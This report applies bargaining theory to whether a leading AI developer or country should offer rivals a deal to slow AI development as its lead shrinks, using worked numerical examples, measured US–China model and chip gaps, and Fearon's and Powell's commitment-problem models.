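# Shrinking bargaining power and when an AI leader should offer a restraint deal

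## What a restraint deal is and how bargaining power is measured

A restraint deal is an agreement in which rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all limit or slow their work on more capable systems. The leader is the company or country with the most capable AI, and a laggard is a rival that is behind but still developing AI. The leader can offer to give up part of its lead in return for restraint on both sides. If the lead is shrinking, it is worth less in bargaining each month, and the leader has to choose whether to offer a deal early, late or never.

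The choice became practical in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately. The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By September, AI executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Competitive pressure makes restraint a matter for bargaining, because a leader that slows down gives up some of its lead and gets the laggard's restraint in return only if they have a deal.

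### Parties and terms

The parties can be companies or governments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that share a risk of disaster, and the two economists think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is about two countries but treats leader and follower as generic roles. The arithmetic of a deal is much the same in either case, but the legal position differs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants coordination both among companies and among governments. He warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Governments are free to sign agreements with each other, but no higher authority will enforce them.

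The strictest restraint deal would pause capability research while safety research continues. Gan's leading example is Plan A, a proposal by forecasters at the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its compute (the chips and data centers it runs), inspectors would count the chips, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters. Milder deals slow the work without stopping it. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing at full speed). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits specifically on using AI to build its own successors.

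A deal can also limit the pace of release. Outsiders can see releases, so this limit is fairly easy to check, but a developer can still improve its models in private. In one variant of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag lets the firm build a bigger lead before the rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A deal that limits only release would still let a developer build a lead this way.

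### Fallback, surplus and bargaining range

A side's fallback is what it expects to get if there is no deal. For AI developers the fallback is usually a continued race, and Gan's illustrative payoffs show why. If its rival advances, a country gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing too. If its rival pauses, the country gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing alone. Advancing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so without an agreement both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

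Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, defines the surplus from a deal as what there is to divide minus the sum of what each side can achieve on its own (its fallback). In Gan's numbers, a deal adds 1.5 for each country. Of that, 0.9 comes from a lower chance of catastrophe (10% under the deal against 40% in a race) and 0.6 from development costs each country avoids.

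The bargaining range is the set of deals that leave both sides better off than their fallbacks. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon gives the example of two parties who can split $100 by agreement or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so it is worth $30 on average to each side. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting. The range exists because fighting is wasteful, and it widens as the waste increases.

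The parties' fallbacks heavily influence where in the range they settle. Muthoo (2000) gives the example of a house sale in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. The seller values the house at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000, so there is £20,000 to share. Suppose a change in the housing market could end the talks, in which case the seller would make a profit of £3,000 elsewhere and the buyer £7,000. Any acceptable price now lies between £53,000 and £63,000, and splitting the difference gives £58,000. If the seller's profit elsewhere were £8,000, the acceptable prices would start at £58,000 and the midpoint would be £60,500. The seller can demand more because the seller has less to lose if the talks break down.

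A well-known argument supports halving the difference. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) survey a model in which two sides take turns making offers and both dislike delay. If each side knows everything relevant about the other, only one outcome is consistent with rational play at every step. The two sides agree at once, and if they are equally patient and the time between offers is very short, they split the surplus equally. A less patient side gets less. Muthoo uses "bargaining power" for a side's share of the surplus and also, more loosely, for anything that improves its terms. A shrinking lead affects the deal mainly by changing the fallback, so a leader can lose bargaining power in the looser sense and still get exactly half of the surplus.

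### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the future is worth 100 points to the leader and the laggard together. A race carries a 40% risk of losing everything, and a deal carries a 10% risk. The expected value is then 60 for the race and 90 for the deal, so the deal creates a surplus of 30. The two risks match the ones Gan uses for illustration, and none of the numbers is based on measurements.

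If the two sides race today, the leader would take 70% of the 60 that remains, so its fallback is 42 and the laggard's is 18. Splitting the surplus from a deal equally adds 15 to each, giving the leader 57 and the laggard 33. A year later, the laggard has closed the gap, and each side would take half of what a race leaves. Both fallbacks are now 30, so each side gets 45 from a deal.

| | Today | A year later |
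|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of a race | 70% | 50% |
| Leader's fallback | 42 | 30 |
| Laggard's fallback | 18 | 30 |
| Surplus | 30 | 30 |
| Leader's bargaining range | 42 to 72 | 30 to 60 |
| Leader's terms, equal split | 57 | 45 |
| Laggard's terms, equal split | 33 | 45 |

A year's delay moves 12 points from the leader to the laggard. With an equal split, the leader gets (value of the deal + leader's fallback − laggard's fallback) / 2, which today is (90 + 42 − 18) / 2 = 57. Over the year, the leader's fallback drops by 12 and the laggard's rises by 12, and each change lowers the leader's share by 6 points.

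The leader gives up part of its lead even in today's deal. Its share of what survives would be 70% after a race but is about 63% (57 out of 90) under the deal. It accepts the smaller share because the total is much larger.

Any fixed division of the surplus, not just an equal split, gives the same loss of 12 from waiting a year. Under Binmore and colleagues' formula, a leader that discounts the future twice as fast as the laggard gets only a third of the surplus, so its terms are 52 today and 40 in a year. If the leader instead makes a single final offer, it gets 72 today and 60 in a year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works through a case of this kind, in which the side making the offer concedes just enough to match the other's fallback and keeps all the savings from avoiding a fight. The loss rises to 18 if the deal simply preserves the shares each side would have had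 in a race, as Gan's model assumes, because the leader would then get 63 today and 45 in a year.

A more serious doubt is that the race may be an outside option, meaning a fallback that a side can take only by leaving the talks for good. An outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the side would get without it. In Muthoo's account, a seller who would get £60,000 from the buyer anyway gains nothing from a rival bid of £59,000, because the threat to take it is empty. A bid above £60,000 raises the price, but only to the level of the bid. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this prediction against the older practice of adding half the surplus to each side's outside option, and the prediction performed well. If the race were an outside option, two equally patient sides would split the 90 points evenly. The leader's 42 would have no effect because it is less than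 45, so the leader would get 45 at both dates and lose nothing by waiting a year.

An AI race does not usually fit that description. Developers keep training models during the talks, so each side still collects the benefits of the race. Muthoo calls this kind of benefit an inside option, and it improves a side's terms as long as neither side has an attractive alternative to walk away to. As in the example of the house, the talks can also collapse for reasons neither side chose, and both sides are then left with the race. Both are reasons to count the 42 and the 18 in full. The case would be weaker if the sides stopped racing during the talks, because the leader would then have to walk out to race again.

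The example also assumes that both sides agree about the race. Fearon points out that optimism on both sides can hide the bargaining range. With these numbers, optimism about winning would do so only if the shares the two sides expect for themselves added up to more than 150%, for instance if the leader expected 80% and the laggard 75%. Doubts about the danger can eliminate the surplus more easily. If both sides put the risk of a race at 15%, the race is worth 85 and the surplus falls to 5, and at 10% it is zero. A leader that wants a deal therefore has to care a lot about how likely the laggard thinks a catastrophe is.

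To give the laggard 33 points instead of 27, the leader has to hand over something real, such as a higher ceiling on the laggard's compute, access to chips, or use of the leader's models. Fearon thinks states can nearly always make their disputes divisible in this way, through payments or by linking one issue to another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But he adds that in practice states often find such intermediate settlements difficult or impossible to arrange. Powell goes further and argues that deals better than fighting exist even over a prize that nobody can divide. For example, the two sides could draw lots for it, but the loser may not honor the result.

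The example simplifies in an important way by assuming that the remaining risk is 40% for a race and 10% for a deal, both today and a year from now. It treats the year in between as free of danger, so delay only moves points from one side to the other. A real year of racing could end in catastrophe, or leave the world with more dangerous systems and less time to make them safe. How much this matters depends on which year it is. Gan's calibration, which is also illustrative, describes an 18-month sprint to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and puts three quarters of the danger in the last 3 months. On those assumptions, little of the danger would fall within an early delay and most of it within a late one.

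The race shares are the least certain numbers. Analysts estimate the US lead over China in months of progress, and no accepted method converts months into a share of the future. A fall from 70% to 50% in one year is a fast decline, which makes the effect easy to see. If the fall were from 70% to 65%, the effect would be only 3 points.

### A worse price, a later deal or no deal

A shrinking lead can do three kinds of harm, which call for different remedies. One is that the leader gets worse terms. The parties sign a deal worth 90 either way, but the leader gets 45 of it instead of 57. The laggard gains exactly what the leader loses, so this matters a great deal to the leader but very little to anyone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe.

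Delaying a deal can hurt everyone. A laggard that could get 33 from a deal today and 45 from one in a year has a reason to stall, and while it stalls, both sides keep racing, with whatever danger that brings.

The worst outcome is no deal, which loses the whole surplus of 30. This can happen even when both sides would gain from signing, because a laggard that will be stronger next year may have no way to bind itself now to this year's terms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

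## How fast an AI lead shrinks

How much a leader loses by waiting depends on how fast its lead shrinks. Gan distinguishes three measures of a lead. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the laggard's capability at one moment, for example in points on a test. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the laggard's current capability. The catch-up time is how long the laggard would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today.

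A laggard can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in progress widens, because the gap also depends on how fast the leader has been moving. In Gan's 18-month sprint, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A laggard three months behind trails by about 4% of the sprint's total progress three months in, and by about half of it at the end. A constant three-month lead could therefore be far more valuable at the end of the sprint than near the start.

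The time a laggard needs to catch up differs from its lag because the laggard learns from the leader. Once the leader stops, the laggard gradually runs out of things to copy.

### Catching a leader that stops

In Gan's model, the laggard's own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its progress each month. The laggard also gains from the leader's work through publication, copying, hiring or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This diffusion closes a fixed share *d* of the gap *G* each month, so the laggard's speed is *a* + *dG*. Diffusion therefore slows as the gap closes.

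If the leader halts, the laggard draws level after

ln(1 + *u*) / *d* months,

where *u* = *dG*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If the laggard had been matching the leader's speed until then, its calendar lag was *G*/(*a* + *dG*). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, and a laggard six months behind needs six months to catch up. The more the laggard depends on diffusion, the higher the ratio.

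Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a four-to-eight-month lag and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. With a six-month lag, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the laggard's progress and closes about 13% of the gap each month. The table applies these figures to a gap of 100 points.

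| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The laggard closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. Had it kept up its initial speed of 16.7 points a month, it would have drawn level in six months.

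Gan inferred the 80% from the 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it, and the 12 months is itself a judgment. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of the laggard's progress if the lag were four months instead of six, and 58% if it were eight.

Gan also runs a fuller version, in which compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The calibrated laggard still needs 12 months to catch up, but one that does more of its own research closes the same six-month lag sooner. It takes 7.6 months if diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress and 6.0 months if diffusion supplies none. A laggard whose compute matches the leader's takes only 4.4 months, less than its lag, because its research capacity keeps growing while the leader is paused. A leader therefore can't work out how long it could pause before being caught from the size of its lead alone.

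### How slowly a leader can move

A leader that slows down without stopping may keep its lead indefinitely. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v* and the laggard's own research speed is *a*, the gap drifts toward (*v* − *a*)/*d*. The laggard never overtakes the leader if *v* is at least *a*, but eventually does if *v* is lower, unless the race ends first.

In the six-month example, the laggard's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's original speed, so the leader could slow down by nearly 80% and stay ahead, but it would have much less time to react to trouble. If the leader halves its speed, the gap shrinks from 100 points to 37, the lag from 6 months to 4.5, and the catch-up time from 12 months to just under 7.

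In the fuller version, Gan expresses the threshold as a share of the leader's compute. A leader racing at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research, but it needs only about 0.86% to stay ahead, because at equal capability the laggard's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader can match the laggard's speed with less than 2% of the compute it uses for research at full speed. A leader that cuts its share to 0.5% loses its lead after about 20 months. These thresholds assume that the laggard can do little without the leader, and they would be much higher against a laggard with strong research of its own.

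The same equation implies that if the leader continues at full speed, the gap in the six-month example stays at 100 points unless something else changes, such as the laggard getting more chips or better access to the leader's work. If the laggard doubled its own research, its lag would settle at about 4.5 months instead of 6, and half of that change would come in the first five months.

### What the measurements compare

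Nobody has measured a catch-up time directly, because no leader has stopped. Nearly all published figures are calendar lags, and most compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is often used to estimate the gap between China and the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, it was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears, so a single reading can be off by weeks.

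*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists lags the group has measured since 2025, both on its general capability index and on narrower tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cover only cybersecurity.

| Models and ability compared | Date | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
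|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, general | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (best US open-weight model), general | December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

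Broader estimates of China's lag are similar. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Western experts put it at roughly six months, and Brookings puts it at several months or more.

Estimates of the lag depend about as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train toward questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although AISI placed it only four to seven months behind.

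Most of the American lead over China seems to have disappeared by early 2025. Some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022, but it was down to months by the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, also dates the decline to that period, and reports that the top American model's advantage in user ratings has since fluctuated in single digits and stood at 2.7% in March 2026.

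The lead in general ability has shown no clear trend since then. Chow reported in July 2026 that new Chinese models had seemingly cut the lead to weeks, but Raschka's figure for December is three months, the same as Epoch AI's for October 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range. The past year's lags therefore give little support to a decline as steep as in the invented bargaining example, where the leader's share of a race fell from 70% to 50% in a year.

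The true lead could be longer than these figures indicate, because they leave out models that American companies have not released. It could also be shorter, because they leave out the best closed Chinese models. Chinese developers now tend to keep their best models closed, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic attributes much of China's ability to keep up to distillation. It says Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect the outputs of American models in bulk and use them to reproduce those models' abilities at a fraction of the cost. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, points out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the best Chinese models have trailed by a consistent few months since early 2025. It thinks a cycle of distillation and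 release explains this regularity better than independent innovation does, and that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months.

Others give Chinese researchers more of the credit. Chow attributes the narrowing to better algorithms and a deliberate strategy of "fast following". Anthropic acknowledges the talent of Chinese researchers but says access to American chips despite export controls has also helped. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centers abroad.

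A steady lag is weak evidence for distillation. In Gan's model, a laggard with no diffusion can stay exactly six months behind if it has half the leader's compute. Chinese developers appear to have much less than half, which suggests that they benefit substantially from the leader's work. But diffusion also includes reading published research and hiring experienced people. Even if diffusion supplied 80% of a laggard's progress, distillation's share would still be unknown. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it accuses.

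Distillation's share of diffusion matters because the leader may be able to limit distillation, for example by detecting fraudulent accounts. In Gan's fuller version, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The effect is larger if the leader keeps advancing. In the simple six-month example, halving diffusion would eventually double the lag to 12 months, with half of the increase coming in roughly the first ten months. Stopping distillation alone would have a smaller effect than halving diffusion unless distillation makes up at least half of diffusion.

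### Why a chip lead shrinks at a different rate

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and sales records to estimate which chips it held. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, and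 Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

The large US chip lead has produced a model lead of only a few months partly because each country divides its chips among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which uses figures from around 2025, gives Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The model lead depends on the compute in a single project, so China could catch up, or even take the lead, by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. Diffusion also shrinks the lead, because a laggard that copies a result does not have to run all the experiments that led to it.

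A lead in models can shrink in a day if a laggard releases a strong model. To close a lead in chips on its own, a laggard has to build factories, and export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, so the chip lead may be growing while the model lead holds steady.

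Different parts of a chip lead can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

By allowing exports, the leader's own government can shrink a chip lead much faster than the laggard's factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

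Both leads affect the leader's fallback. The model lead shows where the two sides stand now, while the chip lead is a better guide to how the rest of a race would go. Suppose the laggard releases a good model and cuts its lag from six months to three. If the leader still has many times the compute, it may expect to do almost as well in a race as before. Exporting chips to the laggard, however, could worsen the leader's prospects long before any benchmark shows a change.

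### When a lead lasts or grows

In Gan's simple model, the gap always moves toward a stable level. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, asks when a lead would keep growing instead. Sytsma models two economies that compete in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Three kinds of feedback can widen these gaps. Advanced AI can speed up the research that improves it, wide use gives the leader experience that makes its systems better, and the income from using AI pays for more hardware. Diffusion and the difficulty of investing quickly counteract this feedback.

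Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions, because the strength of these forces is very uncertain. The laggard caught up in some runs, while in others the feedback was strong enough to turn even a modest early lead into extreme dominance. Rapidly self-improving AI was enough to produce this dominance, but wide use and reinvestment could also produce it without rapid self-improvement. The laggard's countermeasures worked best while the gap was still small. They generally failed once self-improvement was under way, but they could still delay or prevent dominance that came from use and reinvestment.

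The simulations do not show which kind of race is under way now. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor, that developers can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. The last assumption removes one of the main reasons for wanting a restraint deal, so the results describe how a leader's advantage might grow in a race that goes well.

There are early signs of the second kind of feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. A developer of open-weight models gets less of this feedback because other people run its models on their own machines.

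Anthropic's paper contains the most specific forecast of a growing lead. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is increasing. This scenario assumes that the US government closes the gaps in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the adoption of American AI. In the other scenario, the government does not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic reasons that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this advantage will compound as AI does more of the research.

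In the six-month example from Gan's simple model, if the laggard's own research does not change, a lag of more than 12 months requires cutting diffusion by more than half, and a lag of more than 24 months requires cutting it by more than three quarters. Restricting chips alone would do little in the model. Even if the laggard's own research fell to zero, its lag would settle at 7.5 months, because it could keep copying without any research capacity. That assumption is unrealistic, and Anthropic argues that distillation itself takes a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls would slow diffusion too.

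Raschka's figure of three months in December 2026 does not suggest that the lead is moving toward 12 months, although seven months is a short time for new controls to take effect. If the lead is about to grow, the leader will get better terms by waiting, because its fallback without a deal will improve. The other scenario favors offering a deal sooner.

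## Why a shrinking lead can block a deal that both sides want

Offering a deal early does not help a leader that cannot trust the terms to last, because a laggard that will be stronger in a year can demand more then. The standard account of this commitment problem comes from Fearon, who wanted to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would.

In Fearon's account, the problem can arise even when both sides act in good faith, know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and would like to avoid the losses of a fight. No higher authority can hold them to a bargain, so each keeps its word only as long as doing so is in its interest.

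A declining state can fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if nobody ever attacks it. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in return for peace, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Whatever Russia intended in 1914, it would have had reason to push harder once it was stronger. He doubts that this fear caused the war on its own, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

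In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something of value in each of many periods. Each time, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war decides the division from then on. After the first period, the rising state is more likely to win a war, so it demands as much as the declining state will concede without fighting. To avoid war in the first period, the rising state can offer at most everything being divided in that period. If that does not make up for all the worse periods to come, the declining state fights immediately.

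The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to fight early. But when the time comes, it would lose less by giving in than by fighting. An AI leader would have the same difficulty committing to a clause that restarts the race whenever the laggard asks for better terms. In the invented example from the start of this report, racing is worth only 30 points to the leader after a year, so a laggard that offers it 31 can expect it to give in.

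### Powell's condition

Powell shows that preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory share one mechanism, which he reduces to a single inequality. In his model, two sides divide a pie in every period. They can agree on today's division but cannot commit to later ones. Either side can fight instead, which secures it an expected share of everything to come but destroys part of the total.

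Let δ be the value today of one unit received next period. For a patient side, δ is slightly below 1. If each pie is worth 1, all the pies together are worth *V* = 1/(1 − δ) today. Let *D*₀ and *R*₀ be what the declining and rising sides can each secure by fighting today, and let *R*₁ be what the rising side can secure by fighting next period, when it is stronger.

To prevent a fight, the rising side has to offer the declining side at least *D*₀. It can give up the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it will never accept less than *R*₁, because it could get that much by fighting. This leaves at most *V* − *R*₁ for the declining side, worth δ(*V* − *R*₁) today. The declining side therefore fights if

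*D*₀ > 1 + δ(*V* − *R*₁).

All the pies together are worth today's pie plus the discounted value of the rest, so *V* = 1 + δ*V*. The right-hand side is therefore equal to *V* − δ*R*₁. Rearranging and subtracting *R*₀ from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δ*R*₁ − *R*₀ > *V* − (*R*₀ + *D*₀).

The left-hand side is the growth in the rising side's fallback over one period, and the right-hand side is the surplus from a deal. If the fallback grows by more than the surplus, no peaceful division can satisfy both sides at every step, so they fight even though both know it is wasteful. Whether a shift in power counts as "large" therefore depends on its size relative to the surplus.

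*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) explains that a shift in power is "rapid" if it is complete before the two sides can bargain again. If they can adjust their terms while power is shifting, the rising side can extract a series of concessions, each too small for the other side to fight over. Powell discusses a related model in which the two sides bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. They never fight as long as a small concession changes their strength only slightly, but a sudden jump in strength, for instance from gaining a mountain pass, can lead to war. Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large to cause war if fighting destroys a fixed share of what is at stake.

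### The condition in the example

In the example, a deal is worth 90 points in total. A race is worth 42 to the leader and 18 to the laggard today, and 30 to each in a year. If we ignore discounting, the laggard's fallback grows by 12, which is less than the deal's surplus of 30 over a race, so Powell's condition does not hold. It would hold only if the laggard's share of the race's value rose from 30% to more than 80% within the year.

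The two sides can still fail to agree, because Powell's condition only identifies cases in which no later division could work. Suppose the deal lets the laggard keep catching up, and either side can reopen the terms in a year. The leader has to guess how they would then split the 30-point surplus. If it expects the laggard to take all of it, the leader would end up with 30 points, less than the 42 it expects from racing now, so it races and the whole surplus is lost. If it expects an equal split, it would get 45, so it signs. It breaks even if it expects 40% of the surplus, or 12 points.

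In a later chapter, Powell analyzes the case in which the rising side makes all the offers and so keeps the whole surplus. The declining side then fights if it would lose more from the shift than the rising side can hand over immediately. In the example, the laggard could save the deal by handing over at least 12 points at signing. If it handed over exactly 12 and took the whole surplus a year later, the leader would end up with 42 and the laggard with 48, far more than the 18 the laggard expects from a race. But the laggard has to hand over the points now, and its gains come later. Powell calls this a kind of liquidity constraint and notes that borrowing or outside aid would ease it.

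Installments would also help if the lead shrinks gradually. Suppose the laggard gains 12 points over a year, one each month, and pays one point a month. If it misses a payment, the leader can resume racing after losing only about a month's worth of its lead. The same 12-point shift is much harder to handle if it happens all at once, for example because the laggard makes a breakthrough in automating its research.

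### Evidence from experiments

Real wars have many causes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) used laboratory experiments to separate this effect from that of private information, the other main explanation for why rational sides fight. The commitment problem sharply increased how often players ended up in conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. To see whether the laboratory result was realistic, Quek also examined Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War, and concluded that the historical evidence supported the laboratory result.

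In an experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars as long as the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. This supports the idea that a laggard can save a deal with a large enough early offer, at least when both sides see the race as very costly.

These experiments are stronger evidence that the mechanism is real than that it will decide an AI negotiation. The players had only modest sums at stake. The experimenters set the payoffs, whereas an AI leader has to guess how fast its lead will shrink and what the lead is worth.

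### How far an AI race resembles a war

Fearon and Powell assume that a war settles the dispute for good, but wars often don't. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 (64%) ended without a total military victory. They argue that a theory of war should explain how fighting removes the problem that caused the war, and that the usual account of commitment problems explains this only if one side is eliminated.

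This objection is stronger for an AI race. Another year of racing settles the outcome only if it puts the leader too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. In Sytsma's simulations, this happened in some races, while in others the laggard drew level. The leader's fallback is 42 only if it can turn its present lead into 70% of what is left after a race. If the laggard would draw level during the race, the fallback is already closer to 30, and the leader protects very little by refusing a deal.

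The commitment problem is more serious if the deal itself shrinks the lead. There is little evidence in the measured lags that the leader is losing ground while both sides race. But on the estimates Gan uses, a laggard would catch up about 12 months after the leader stopped. A deal that capped both sides at the leader's current level would have the same effect, because the laggard could keep advancing until it reached the cap. The leader would then lose a lead that it might have kept by racing.

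Finland had a similar problem in 1939. In Fearon's account, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. An AI leader takes the same risk if it gives the laggard chips or access to its best models in exchange for restraint, since both would strengthen the laggard in the next round of bargaining. Money or trade concessions would be safer.

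A war reliably destroys lives and property, whereas the main harm from an AI race is a chance of catastrophe, which the two sides may think is small. The race also produces useful technology. The lower the two sides think the risk is, the smaller the shift that can block a deal. If both put the risk of a race at 15% instead of 40%, the surplus is only 5 points, while the same shift in race shares is worth 17. Powell's condition then holds easily, and even a leader that expected to take the whole later surplus would refuse to sign without an immediate payment.

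A war also requires somebody to attack, whereas a leader that rejects an AI deal can carry on as before. An AI deal is therefore easier to refuse than a peace settlement. The refusal is also easier to reverse, because the leader can return to the talks a month later. The full surplus of 30 is lost only if the race ends without a deal.

### What a laggard could hand over

A payment solves the commitment problem only if the leader can keep it when the laggard later reopens the terms. Money would qualify, and so would goods the laggard has already delivered, but a promise of future restraint would not. The laggard's models and research would probably be worth little to a leader that already has better ones.

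A country could also make concessions outside AI, for example in a trade dispute, but they may have to be very large. In the example, the whole future is worth 100 points, so concessions worth 12 points could be more than any country can offer out of its present wealth. The concessions would be more manageable if the lead affected only a few years' profits.

A lagging company could give the leader shares in itself. If the laggard later took the whole surplus and ended up with 60 points, a 20% stake would be worth the 12 points the leader needs. This works between companies because courts enforce ownership, but governments cannot rely on courts in their dealings with each other. Even between companies, competition authorities might object to a leading AI company owning a fifth of its closest rival.

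The laggard could also give up some of the chips it would use to catch up. This would compensate the leader and also make the shift in power smaller, because the laggard's future power would come from those chips.

### Freezing the lead

Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why a rising state would let its growth provoke a war when it could offer to limit that growth. In his model, two states bargain over both territory and the resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. The rising state can make a credible promise not to demand more later by giving up enough of those resources that it will be too weak to do so. War then never happens, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

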